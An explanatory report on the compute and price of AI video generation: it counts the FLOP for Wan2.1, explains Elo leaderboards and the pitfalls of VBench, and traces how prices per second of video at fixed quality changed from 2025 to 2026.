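# The compute cost of generating video with AI: trends, and the shares of algorithms and hardware

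## How a video model turns computing power into a clip

AI video models are neural networks that generate short clips, usually from a written description (the prompt) and sometimes from a still image. OpenAI's Sora brought the field wide attention in February 2024, and Kuaishou's Kling, Runway's Gen-3 and Google's Veo 2 followed within the year. The companies behind these models keep them closed, but other developers publish open models, which anyone can download and run. *Wan* (Wan Team, 2025) describes the design of one such model, Alibaba's Wan2.1. The larger version, Wan2.1-14B, has 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It is a good model for counting operations because its dimensions are public and several groups have timed it.

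Generating even a short clip takes a lot of arithmetic. *Sparse Attention for Visual Generation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wan2.1 takes about 56 minutes to generate a five-second 720p clip on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. *JetDiffusion* (Wu, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports generating a clip of about the same size in roughly four seconds, using a heavily modified version of the 14-billion-parameter model on a much newer chip, the GB300. Part of the speedup comes from doing less arithmetic and part from faster chips. The first step in separating the two is to find which parts of the process use the most arithmetic.

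### From prompt to pixels

Take a clip of 77 frames, each 768 pixels high and 1,280 wide. At Wan's 16 frames per second it lasts 4.8 seconds.

A separate network called a text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called text tokens. Wan's encoder always produces 512 text tokens, padding short prompts and cutting long ones, so a ten-word prompt takes as much computation as a full paragraph. The encoder uses far less computation than the steps that follow.

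The clip contains 77 × 768 × 1,280 pixels with three colour values each, or about 227 million numbers. Processing them all directly would take too much computation, so video models work on a version compressed by a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder shrinks real videos during training, and the decoder turns the compressed form back into pixels. Wan's autoencoder shrinks a video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, and it stores 16 numbers at every point of the smaller grid. It compresses the first frame in space only, so 77 frames become 1 + 76/4 = 20 time slices, each a grid of 96 × 160 points. That leaves 4.9 million numbers, about a forty-sixth of the original.

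The main network then groups these points into 2 × 2 squares. Each square is one latent token, the unit the network processes, and represents a patch of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames. The whole clip has 20 × 48 × 80 = 76,800 latent tokens.

Generation starts with no picture at all. The program fills the compressed grid with random noise, and the network removes the noise bit by bit, which is what makes Wan a video diffusion model. The training method explains why this takes so many stages. During training, the program takes a real compressed clip x₁ and some random noise x₀ and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

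x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network receives the mixture, t, and the text tokens, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction.

To generate, the program runs the same process forwards from pure noise. It asks the network for a direction, moves a short distance along it, and asks again. One big jump would fail for a simple reason. Pure noise is compatible with a vast number of clips, and under a squared-error penalty the best single prediction is the average of the directions to all of them. An average of many clips is a blur. After a short move fewer clips remain compatible, so the next prediction is sharper. Each of these moves is a denoising step, and Wan typically takes about 50. (Distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's output in far fewer passes, can bring that down to three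 or four.)

Most steps need two runs of the network, because of a technique called guidance. Left to its plain predictions, a diffusion model tends to follow the prompt only loosely. So at each step the program runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

direction = without + w × (with − without)

The example code on Wan's (2025) model card for *Wan2.1 FLF2V 14B 720P* sets w to 5. In practice, the run "without the prompt" often uses a list of things to avoid in place of the prompt, and Wan's list includes "overexposed", "extra fingers" and "walking backwards". One run of the network over the whole clip is called a pass. Guidance doubles the computation because each step needs two passes, so 50 steps take 100 passes.

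After the last step, the decoder turns the compressed grid into pixels. Wu and colleagues timed the full sequence for the unmodified Wan2.1-14B on one GB300. The 100 passes took 487.6 seconds, about 99.7% of the total, and everything else, including text encoding and decoding, took 1.4 seconds.

### Inside one pass

The network that makes the passes is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It is a stack of layers with identical structure. Wan's card lists the 14-billion-parameter model as having 40 layers and a width of 5,120, so each latent token inside the network is a list of 5,120 numbers.

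Every layer updates every token, partly by multiplying each token's numbers separately by large grids of parameters, called weights. The layer also has to share information between tokens, because a hand in one corner of frame 10 has to match its arm and the same hand in frame 50. It does this through attention. The layer computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the key of every token in the clip, then uses the results to give the token a weighted sum of all the values. A smaller operation of the same kind, cross-attention, links the video tokens to the 512 text tokens.

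With 76,800 tokens, each layer makes 76,800² comparisons, or about 5.9 billion. Some earlier video models avoided this by comparing tokens within each frame in one operation and across time in another. Wan, like most of its contemporaries, compares every token with every other, which helps it render complex motion but makes attention the largest part of the computation.

### Counting the operations

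The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two terms cover nearly all the FLOP in a pass:

**FLOP per clip = passes × (2 × P × n + 4 × n² × d × L)**

P is the number of parameters, n the number of latent tokens, d the width and L the number of layers.

The first term counts the operations that involve the model's weights. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by one number from the token and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter per token. The second term covers attention. Comparing one query with one key takes 2 × d operations, because the model multiplies d = 5,120 pairs of numbers and adds up the products. Weighting one value and adding it to the sum takes another 2 × d. That gives 4 × d for each pair of tokens, and there are n² pairs in each of L layers. The *Wan* report gives the same factor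 of 4 for attention in a forward pass. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) derives a longer version of the formula, with separate terms for cross-attention, the text encoder and the decoder, and finds that the extra terms are minor.

For the 77-frame clip the numbers are:

- weights: 2 × 14 billion × 76,800 = 2.15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP
- attention: 4 × 76,800² × 5,120 × 40 = 4.83 × 10¹⁵ FLOP
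- one pass: 6.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP
- 100 passes: 6.98 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁷

The short formula slightly overestimates the total because about 2 billion of Wan's parameters, in cross-attention, process only the 512 text tokens and not the 76,800 video tokens. Correcting for this lowers the total by about 4%, to 6.7 × 10¹⁷, a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

For video, the number of arithmetic operations predicts running time unusually well. A chip's speed can be limited by how fast it does arithmetic or by how fast data arrives from memory. Delavande and colleagues calculated that on an Nvidia H100, the main operations of a video transformer become limited by arithmetic once a clip has more than about 600 tokens, and real clips have tens of thousands.

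Wu and colleagues measured an average of 4.88 seconds per pass for this clip on a GB300. Dividing 6.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by 4.88 seconds gives 1,430 trillion operations per second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* page lists the chip's peak at 2,500 trillion per second for the 16-bit numbers that the unmodified model uses, so the chip ran at 57% of its peak, a share called utilization. No chip reaches 100% on real work, and Delavande and colleagues cite a range of 30 to 63% for large transformers on the H100, so the FLOP count is consistent with the measured time.

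They agree only roughly, though. In a separate benchmark on the same type of chip, Wu and colleagues timed a standard pass at 6.13 seconds, which implies a utilization of 46%. Software and test conditions can evidently change the time by a quarter even when the arithmetic is the same.

As another check, Delavande and colleagues ran Wan2.1-14B on an H100 at 81 frames of 720 × 1,280, a nearly identical workload of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It took 1,875 seconds, which means the chip averaged 37% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. They report a higher utilization of 45.6% for the smaller Wan model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. That figure is probably too high, because they calculated it using a width of 2,048 and 32 layers, while Wan's model card lists 1,536 and 30. With the model card's dimensions, utilization is about 31%, which is closer to the large model's 37%.

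### Longer and sharper clips

Doubling the number of tokens doubles the formula's weight term but quadruples its attention term. For Wan2.1-14B, the two terms are equal at about 34,000 tokens. A five-second clip at 480p has almost exactly that many tokens, and a 720p clip has many more.

| Clip | Latent tokens | Weights, 10¹⁵ FLOP per pass | Attention, 10¹⁵ FLOP per pass | Attention's share | Total relative to the 77-frame clip |
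|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 frames, 480 × 832 | 32,760 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49% | 0.26 |
| 77 frames, 768 × 1,280 | 76,800 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 69% | 1 |
| 157 frames, 768 × 1,280 | 153,600 | 4.3 | 19.3 | 82% | 3.4 |
| 77 frames, 1,536 × 2,560 | 307,200 | 8.6 | 77.3 | 90% | 12.3 |

Doubling the length multiplies the compute by 3.4, so each second of the longer clip takes 1.7 times as much compute as each second of the shorter one. A figure for compute per second of video is therefore of little use without the clip's length. Doubling both the width and height quadruples the tokens and multiplies the compute by about 12. The last two rows are only arithmetic. The Wan Team trained the model on five-second clips at up to 720p, and it might not make a good clip at the sizes in those rows.

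Delavande and colleagues give steeper rules of thumb, a factor of 4 for doubling the length and 16 for doubling both height and width. The formula approaches these factors when attention accounts for nearly all the computation, and a five-second 720p clip has not reached that point. The general shape holds up well in their tests on the smaller Wan model, where they varied one setting at a time. Predicted running times were off by an average of 14% across resolutions and 10.5% across lengths. The error was only 1.9% across step counts from 1 to 200, as expected if every step repeats the same work.

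Attention takes about two thirds of the time because, according to the formula, it accounts for 69% of the operations in a pass of the 77-frame clip. Wu and colleagues timed a single attention call at 79.44 milliseconds. Each of the 40 layers makes one such call, so attention takes 3.18 of the 4.88 seconds, or 65%. This is slightly below its share of operations because the attention code ran somewhat closer to the chip's peak speed than the rest of the pass did.

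This share limits how much time can be saved by skipping most of the comparisons (sparse attention). Even if attention took no time, a pass of this clip would still take 1.7 seconds, so sparse attention alone cannot make it three times as fast. The possible saving is larger for longer sequences. The *Wan* report puts attention at up to 95% of training time for sequences of a million tokens, and the formula puts it at 97% of the operations.

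### What can make a clip cheaper

Dividing the operation count by the speed that a chip actually sustains gives the running time, and multiplying by the hourly cost of the chip gives money:

**cost of a clip = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization) × cost of chip time**

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, estimates that an hour of computing on a GB300 costs $2.31 for a very large cloud company that owns the chip and $5.00 for a customer renting at retail. At those rates, running the unmodified model for 489 seconds costs between 31 and 68 cents.

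People use "hardware progress" for three different things, and only two of them appear in this equation.

*Faster chips* raise the peak speed, measured in operations per second. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the GB300 at 2,500 trillion, a gain of about 2.5 times. Such comparisons depend heavily on the number format, since the GB300 reaches 5,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion with 4-bit ones. *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) advertises a 7.5-fold gain over the H100's generation, but it compares the new chip's 4-bit speed with the old chip's 8-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is again about 2.5 times.

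*Hardware price-performance* is the number of operations per second per dollar of chip. A new chip that is 2.5 times as fast and costs 2.5 times as much finishes a clip sooner but saves no money. Price-performance also depends on whether the user pays the owner's cost or the retail rate. At peak speed, a dollar of GB300 time buys about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations at the owner's cost given by SemiAnalysis and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ at the retail rate.

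*More chips* means a larger number in use, which raises the total amount of video the world can generate. It can also shorten the wait for a single clip. The Wan Team split one clip across several chips, and the speed rose nearly in proportion to the number of chips. But ten chips running for one minute cost as much as one chip running for ten minutes, so growth in the number of chips is not evidence that a clip has become cheaper to make.

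Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed quality on a fixed chip. It improves when a model needs fewer passes or when each pass needs fewer operations. Better software can also be counted here, since it raises utilization without changing the chip. Some improvements depend on both algorithms and hardware. Quantization, which stores and multiplies numbers with fewer bits, is a change of method, but 4-bit arithmetic gives its full benefit only on chips with circuits built for it.

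Price is what a customer pays for a clip, and it can fall without any technical change if competition forces sellers to accept a lower margin.

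## Choosing a measure of cost and a measure of quality

The measured reduction in the compute needed to generate a clip can vary widely with the measure used. Wu and colleagues report that their modified Wan2.1-14B is 273 times as fast as the original on an RTX 5090, a consumer chip, and 119 times as fast on a GB300. On the RTX 5090, the modified model took 11.64 seconds, while the original's time was estimated at 3,177 seconds because it does not fit in the chip's memory. Part of the 273-fold speedup comes from a smaller decoder, and with the same decoder for both models the factor is 203. The number of operations falls only about 88-fold, because the modified model makes three passes instead of 100, each with a tenth of the attention. Much of the remaining speedup comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which runs faster on the chip but counts the same in FLOPs.

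All of these figures are defensible, but they describe different things. Measuring a trend requires first choosing which cost to track and at what quality.

### Five measures of cost

| Measure | What it is good for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Comparing methods, whatever the chip | Ignores number format and utilization; needs a model's dimensions, which closed developers rarely publish |
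| Chip-seconds | Comparing methods and software on one chip | Means little across different chips |
| Rental dollars | Finding what it costs to run a model oneself | Moves with the rental market |
| List price | Finding what a customer pays | Includes the seller's margin |
| Energy | Estimating electricity use and load on the grid | Depends on the chip, and on whether the count includes cooling |

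Chip-seconds are the number of chips multiplied by the seconds each one works, so they differ from waiting time. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes generation times that are waiting times. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* defines them as the time from sending the request to downloading the finished video, including any time in a queue. They are useful to a customer but are a poor measure of compute.

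A cost comparison in rental dollars should use the same hourly rate for both clips. SemiAnalysis gives an owner's cost and a retail rate for a GB300. The original Wan clip costs 31 cents at the first and 68 cents at the second, and the accelerated clip costs 0.26 and 0.57 cents. The original is 119 times as expensive at either rate. Pricing the original at the retail rate and the accelerated clip at the owner's cost would raise the ratio to 257.

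For closed models, the list price is often the only cost outsiders can see, and it can change a lot while the model's name stays the same. The price of Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) fell from $20.16 to $10.08 a minute between two of the leaderboards discussed below, and neither page shows whether Kuaishou found a cheaper way to run the model or accepted a smaller margin.

FLOP and chip-seconds on a fixed chip are the right measures of how much algorithms have improved. List prices are suitable for estimating what buyers will pay for video, but they do not separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware to price changes without further evidence. Energy use must be estimated separately because sellers of video rarely publish it.

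### How blind votes become a rating

Quality is harder to measure than cost. The most direct method is to ask people which of two clips they prefer. On Artificial Analysis, evaluators watch two videos that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and pick one. The company screens its evaluators and does not count votes from the general public. Evaluators can vote only after each video has played for at least eight seconds. About one matchup in five is a test with a widely agreed answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails these tests.

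A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into ratings. It gives each model one number, R, and assumes that the chance of a vote for A over B depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the usual Elo scale the formula is:

**P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

A model has a 50% chance of winning a vote against a model with the same rating. The chance rises to 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. The fitted ratings are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of other matchups connects them.

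The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating would change none of the probabilities. The votes therefore cannot determine where the scale starts. Artificial Analysis sets this by fixing the rating of an anchor model, Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), at 1000.

Percentages of a rating are therefore meaningless. A rival site, Arena (2026), describes the best open model on its board, MiniMax H3, as having 95% of the frontier score, because it rates 1456 and the leader 1541. Subtracting 1000 from every rating would be equally legitimate, and would give the same model 84%. The gap of 85 points is meaningful because it implies that voters would choose the leader over MiniMax H3 about 62% of the time.

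### Joining ratings from different dates

To follow the price of a fixed quality, one would like to take a rating from last year and look for the cheapest model with that rating today. This works only if the two ratings are on the same scale, and often they are not. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from about the middle of 2026, had Seedance 1.5 pro as its anchor. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, from the autumn, uses the Kling anchor. Three models have a known value in both versions:

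| Model | Earlier board | v2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1093 | 1000 | −93 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 958 | 885 | −73 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 976 | 836 | −140 |

LTX-2.3 Pro's score fell by 73 points in a few months, but that doesn't mean the model got worse. A new anchor alone would have lowered all three models' scores by 93 points, yet Fast went from 18 points ahead of Pro on the earlier board to 49 points behind on the later one. Artificial Analysis regularly retires prompts that no longer separate the models and changes which models are in the pool, so the order can change from one board to the next.

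The conversion is more accurate when the boards share more models. Ten models appear under the same name in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and in its successor, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. Their ratings fell by between 41 and 72 points, with an average of 53. Google's Veo 3.1, for instance, went from 1084 to 1028, and subtracting the average drop from its old rating predicts 1031. But Kling, the new anchor, fell by 72. Using Kling alone to convert the ratings would put PixVerse V6 at 993, when its actual new rating is 1024. It is therefore best to average over every shared model and treat the scatter, here about 12 points, as an error margin. Ratings cannot be converted between boards that share no models.

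Ratings on some boards stay stable without conversion. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* reproduces Arena's ratings from early 2026, with Sora 2 Pro at 1368, Veo 3.1 (with audio) at 1370 and Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1257. On 1 December, the same models were at 1368, 1364 and 1257. Arena ratings from those two dates can reasonably go on one chart, but not together with ratings from Artificial Analysis, whose mid-2026 board had Sora 2 Pro at 1072.

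Even on a stable scale, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard probably understates how fast the price of adequate quality has fallen for customers with simple requests. The company writes its prompts to separate frontier models, which already handle simple requests well. Two models may be far apart on a crowd scene with dialogue but nearly equal on a slow shot of a teacup.

### Automatic scores and their weakness

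Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so most research papers report VBench, an automatic benchmark from 2024. Programs score the generated clips on 16 dimensions. As *DisCa* (2026) explains, seven of them, such as motion smoothness and flickering, make up a Quality score, and nine, such as whether the right objects appear in the right colours, make up a Semantic score. Quality counts four times as much:

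**Total = (4 × Quality + Semantic) ÷ 5**

Anyone can run VBench on an open model, which is a major advantage, but its scores are sensitive to choices unrelated to the model. VBench's prompts are short, and some developers first have a language model expand them into detailed descriptions. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this rewriting on the smaller Wan2.1-1.3B. Over five seeds (sets of starting noise), it raised the model's total from 79.72 to 84.36, a gain of 4.6 points. In single-seed tests, the gain was 3.7 points at the researchers' own settings and 3.9 at the settings Wan recommends. Most of the gain came from the Semantic score, as one would expect, since a prompt that spells out every object is easier to satisfy.

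A difference of about four points is large on this scale. With plain prompts, the four 14-billion-parameter systems that Wu and colleagues compared scored within 2.5 points of one another. The small model with rewritten prompts scores higher than the unmodified 14B model with plain prompts (84.36 against 81.82), and each of its passes takes about 1/39 as much arithmetic, though on a smaller and shorter clip. A reader who took these two scores from different papers could mistakenly report a 39-fold gain in efficiency with better quality.

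Rewriting prompts can also erase a difference between models. The accelerated 14B model scored 1.4 points higher than the original on one seed with plain prompts, but 0.1 points lower when both models used rewritten prompts. Scores also vary by seed. The original model's total had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across five seeds, so a one-point lead on a single seed is weak evidence that one model is better.

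The scores also separate good models poorly, because these models have nearly reached the top of several dimensions. *VBench-2.0* (2025) already described many aspects of visual plausibility as approaching saturation. When *WorldJen* (2026) ran VBench on six models, the scores differed by less than three points on most dimensions, and the measures of consistency over time were about 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1. In *DisCa*, the Quality scores of two accelerated versions of a model differed by only 0.9%, even though one produced an obviously malformed clip and the other did not.

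Human preferences do not follow VBench totals closely either. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) reports a high VBench total for its own model among open models, but also a blind study in which people clearly preferred Wan2.1-14B. In a viewer study by Wu and colleagues, nearly equal VBench leads corresponded to different levels of preference. Their system led the original Wan by 2.2 VBench points and got 49% of the preferences, counting a tie as half a vote. It led TurboDiffusion, another accelerated system, by 2.5 points and got 67.5%, equivalent to a lead of about 127 Elo points.

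VBench is still useful for catching a change that badly damages a model, provided both versions use the same prompts and several seeds. A blind vote between a faster version and the original is much better evidence that the faster version is as good.

### Keeping the clip the same

The compute cost per second of video depends on the clip's resolution, length, frame rate and sound. Comparisons are most likely to be wrong when a table leaves out one of these.

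Frame rate affects how much compute a clip requires. Artificial Analysis requests 24 frames per second from models that support it, while Wan generates 16. At 24 frames per second, the five-second Wan clip would require 50% more tokens and twice as many operations. Comparing compute per frame would then give a different trend from comparing compute per second of video.

Converting prices between resolutions is even less reliable. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and a model like Wan would need about 4.2 times as many operations to generate a five-second clip. But in mid-2026, Kling 3.0 cost $15.12 a minute for its 720p Standard version and $20.16 for 1080p Pro, only a third more. Finding two prices at the same resolution is better than adjusting one of them.

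Artificial Analysis sets a useful standard of 10-second clips at 1080p, 24 frames per second and a 16:9 aspect ratio, or the closest that a model offers. Its older pages use other definitions. *Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* gives prices for a five-second 720p video, and *Veo 2 Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* gives them for a five-second 1080p video. A price series copied from the site over time could therefore jump only because the definition changed. The site also labels endpoints as "Modified" when a provider has altered the model to make it faster or cheaper, for example by distillation. It may hide these endpoints from the default view, which can then omit some of the cheapest video on sale.

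Artificial Analysis rates clips with and without sound in separate pools, so one model can have two scores. On the mid-2026 boards, Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) scored 1232 without audio and 1099 with it. A comparison between a silent model from 2024 and a new model should use the silent board and, if the seller offers one, the new model's price without sound.

The price per video also depends on the clip's length. Arena lists a median cost per video of $3.20 for Veo 3.1 and $1.00 for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, a 3.2-fold difference, but the difference per second is fourfold. Artificial Analysis gives Veo's price as $24 a minute, or 40 cents a second, so $3.20 buys eight seconds. Google Cloud charges 10 cents a second for Gemini Omni Flash, so $1.00 buys ten. Arena lists the newer Omni 1.2 Flash at $0.70 per video, which could reflect a 30% price cut or a seven-second clip.

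### Counting the takes that people throw away

Most users discard some of what they generate. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to video models, argues that the right metric is the cost of a usable finished clip, including retries. The correction is simple:

**price per usable second = list price per second × attempts per usable clip**

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting a usable clip takes 1/p attempts on average. At 10 cents per second of generated video, a usable second costs 20 cents if half the attempts succeed and 40 cents if a quarter do.

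Averaging success rates across prompts can understate the number of attempts needed per clip. Suppose half of someone's prompts succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The average success rate is 50%, which would imply two attempts per clip. But the easy prompts take 1.25 attempts on average and the hard ones take five, so the true average is 3.1.

Some requests fail no matter how many attempts are made. For The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), reporters asked the leading platforms for particular dances, and none of the videos showed the requested dance. When every attempt fails, the cost of a usable clip is infinite, and a lower price per second does not change that. A better model could make the cost finite even at the same price per second.

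An Elo rating cannot supply the success rate p, because it measures which clip people prefer, and they may prefer one of two unusable clips. Success rates also vary so much with the task that a rate from one studio will not apply to another. Any general figure for the number of attempts per usable clip is therefore an assumption, and the calculation should show the result with and without it.

### A worked example

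In May 2026 Sapiens AI launched Agnes-Video-V2.0 at $0.30 a minute. WaveSpeedAI called it a price disruptor in *Agnes-Video-V2.0 Lands at $0.30/min*. Seedance 2.0 720p cost $9.07 a minute on the earlier image-to-video board with audio, about 30 times as much.

Seedance was rated much higher than Agnes, at 1191 to 920, a gap that implies voters would choose Seedance about 83% of the time. WaveSpeedAI's post also concluded that Agnes was no replacement for Seedance. A fairer comparison is with LTX-2 Fast, an October 2025 model rated 929 on the same board. Its nine-point lead over Agnes is within the margins of error. LTX-2 Fast cost 4 cents a second ($2.40 a minute), while Agnes cost half a cent a second. At matched quality, the price gap therefore shrinks from 30-fold to eightfold.

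Discarded takes add to the price of usable video. The attempt counts here are invented for illustration. If both models need three attempts per usable clip, the price rises to 12 cents for LTX-2 Fast and 1.5 cents for Agnes, and the ratio is still eight. If Agnes needs five attempts and LTX-2 Fast three, the ratio falls to 4.8. At such prices, the cost of an editor's time also starts to matter. An editor paid $30 an hour costs 0.83 cents for every second spent watching takes, which is more than Agnes charges to generate a second of video.

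That leaves a real difference in list price of roughly five- to eightfold for similar clips. The cause could be a cheaper model, cheaper chips or a company selling at a loss to win customers, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

### Checking a claim that video became N times cheaper

- **Which cost fell?** A lower list price is not evidence of less compute, and a shorter wait may only mean more chips.
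- **What was the starting point?** The old figure should be a measurement, made with the best method available at the time. A slow baseline that nobody would have used inflates N.
- **Did anything else change?** Look for a different chip, number format, decoder or hourly rate on the two sides.
- **Is the quality the same?** Ratings should come from one version of one board, or from two that share several models. If the cheaper model is worse, N is too high for a fixed quality. If it is better, N is too low.
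- **If the evidence is VBench, were the prompts the same?** Either both sides rewrote them or neither did, and the lead should be larger than the spread between seeds.
- **Is it the same kind of clip?** Compare prices per second, at equal resolution, length, frame rate and sound.
- **How many attempts does a usable clip take?** If nobody measured this, see how far N moves under a few plausible values.

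## What the price record shows

Google charged 40 cents per second of video from its leading model in autumn 2025, and 7 cents per second from a newer model in November 2026. But Lightricks more than tripled the price of its fast model over three versions, ByteDance raised the cost per clip almost eightfold for some subscribers, and OpenAI closed its video service. Video of a given quality costs less than it did a year ago, but the price record is too short and uneven to support a single yearly rate of decline.

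### Prices from 2025 to December 2026

Measuring a price trend at fixed quality requires a quality rating for each price. The oldest model in Artificial Analysis's pools with sound is Sora 2 Pro, from September 2025. Prices from 2023 and 2024, when companies first sold video generation, have no rating on that scale, so the series starts in 2025.

Google's prices form the longest series from a single seller. Veo 2, which made silent clips, cost $0.35 a second, according to an undated copy of Google's price page hosted by the developer-tools company Apidog. Veo 3 added sound and cost $0.75 a second. By October 2025 Google had cut that by 47%, to $0.40, and had cut the lighter Veo 3 Fast from $0.40 to $0.15, according to Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. Google's own announcement, *Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast*, does not list these prices. The same release added 1080p output.

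Google bills its next model, Gemini Omni Flash, by the token, which here means a billing unit and not a latent token. Google charges $17.50 per million output tokens and counts 5,792 of them in each second of 720p video:

5,792 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.101 per second

Nangia (2026) announced a 30% price cut with the new version on 5 November 2026, in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, gives the new rate as $12 per million tokens, or $0.07 a second at 720p. Arena's figure of $0.70 per video for the new version is the price of ten seconds at this rate. A second costs $0.023 at 360p, $0.104 at 1080p and $0.209 at 4K. Video at 1080p and 4K uses upsampling, a separate stage that enlarges the picture.

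For most other developers, the Artificial Analysis leaderboards give a price per minute taken from the developer's own rates. MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, is too new to appear in the copies of the leaderboards used here. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) reported its price on 25 November 2026 in *AI影片生成再掀價格戰*.

The table gives each model's release date and its earliest available price, with any later price after an arrow. Ratings are on the August 2026 scale for image-to-video with sound. Ratings marked ≈ come from the October board, with 53 points added to correct for the average difference between the two boards.

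| Released | Model | Resolution | Price per second | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Veo 3 | Veo 2 (silent) | not stated | $0.35 | none | Apidog |
| 2025 | Veo 3 | 720p, then 1080p | $0.75 → $0.40 | none | Neowin |
| Oct 2025 | LTX-2 Fast | 1080p or nearest | $0.04 | 929 | Artificial Analysis |
| Dec 2025 | Sora 2 (December) | 1080p or nearest | $0.10 | 1080 on the text board | Artificial Analysis |
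| Dec 2025 | Seedance 1.5 Pro | 1080p or nearest | $0.20 | 1000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Jan 2026 | Grok Imagine | 720p | $0.07 | 1076 | Artificial Analysis |
| Jan 2026 | Veo 3.1 | 1080p | $0.40 | 1084 | Artificial Analysis |
| Jan 2026 | Vidu Q3 Pro | 1080p or nearest | $0.16 → $0.12 | 1060 | Artificial Analysis |
| Feb 2026 | Kling 3.0 Pro | 1080p | $0.34 → $0.17 | 1072 | Artificial Analysis |
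| Mar 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | 720p | $0.15 | 1191 | Artificial Analysis |
| May 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash | 720p | $0.10 | 1182 | Google |
| Jul 2026 | MiniMax H3 | 768p at the later price | $0.13 → $0.08 | 1184 | Artificial Analysis |
| Jul 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | 1080p | $0.57 | ≈1191 | Artificial Analysis |
| Aug 2026 | LTX-2.5 Fast | 1080p or nearest | $0.13 | 1043 | Artificial Analysis |
| Oct 2026 | FLUX 3 Max | 720p | $0.04 | ≈1191 | Artificial Analysis |
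| Nov 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 720p | $0.07 | none | TrustList |
| Nov 2026 | MAGI-2 | 1080p | $0.08 | none | Liberty Times |

Some apparent price changes in this record come from differences in resolution or sound. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini Omni Flash at $6.00 a minute in August and its 1.1 version at $9.12 in October, although Google charged the same token rate for both. The ratio of 1.52 almost matches the ratio between the 1080p and 720p prices of Omni 1.2, so Artificial Analysis had probably switched to the 1080p price. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives the price of Veo 3.1 with sound as $12 a minute, half the $24 on the leaderboards. The reseller Pika charges $0.40 a second ($24 a minute) with sound and $0.20 a second ($12 a minute) without, so the article's figure is probably the price without sound.

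### The fall at fixed quality

The method is to set a minimum rating and find the cheapest model that reaches it at two dates. Scaling the ratio of the two prices to twelve months gives a yearly rate:

**yearly rate = (earlier price ÷ later price)^(12 ÷ months between them)**

In January 2026, the cheapest model scoring at least 1060 was Grok Imagine, at $4.20 per minute of video. In October, it was FLUX 3 Max, at $2.55. Both prices are for 720p video with sound. The price fell by a factor of 1.65 in nine months, equivalent to a factor of about 1.9 per year (1.65^(12/9)).

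Other minimum ratings give very different answers:

| Minimum rating | Cheapest at the start, per minute | Cheapest at the end, per minute | Fall | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 | LTX-2 Fast, $2.40 (Oct 2025) | Agnes-Video-V2.0, $0.30 (Aug 2026) | 8-fold in 10 months | 12-fold |
| 925 | LTX-2 Fast, $2.40 (Oct 2025) | LTX-2 Fast, $2.40 (Aug 2026) | none | none |
| 1000 | Seedance 1.5 Pro, $11.86 (Dec 2025) | FLUX 3 Max, $2.55 (Oct 2026) | 4.7-fold in 10 months | 6.3-fold |
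| 1060 | Grok Imagine, $4.20 (Jan 2026) | FLUX 3 Max, $2.55 (Oct 2026) | 1.6-fold in 9 months | 1.9-fold |
| 1180 | Gemini Omni Flash, $6.00 (May 2026) | FLUX 3 Max, $2.55 (Oct 2026) | 2.4-fold in 5 months | 7.8-fold |

The rating cutoffs in the top two rows are only five points apart, less than the margin of error on either model's rating. Agnes is rated exactly 920, so it counts in one row but not the next, and excluding it changes the result from a 12-fold yearly fall in price to no fall.

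The third row leaves out Sora 2, which sold for $6.00 a minute in December 2025 but does not appear on the image-to-video board. It would very likely have reached a score of 1000 there, since it was 80 points ahead of Seedance 1.5 Pro on the text-to-video board. Starting from Sora 2's price lowers the yearly rate from 6.3-fold to 2.8-fold.

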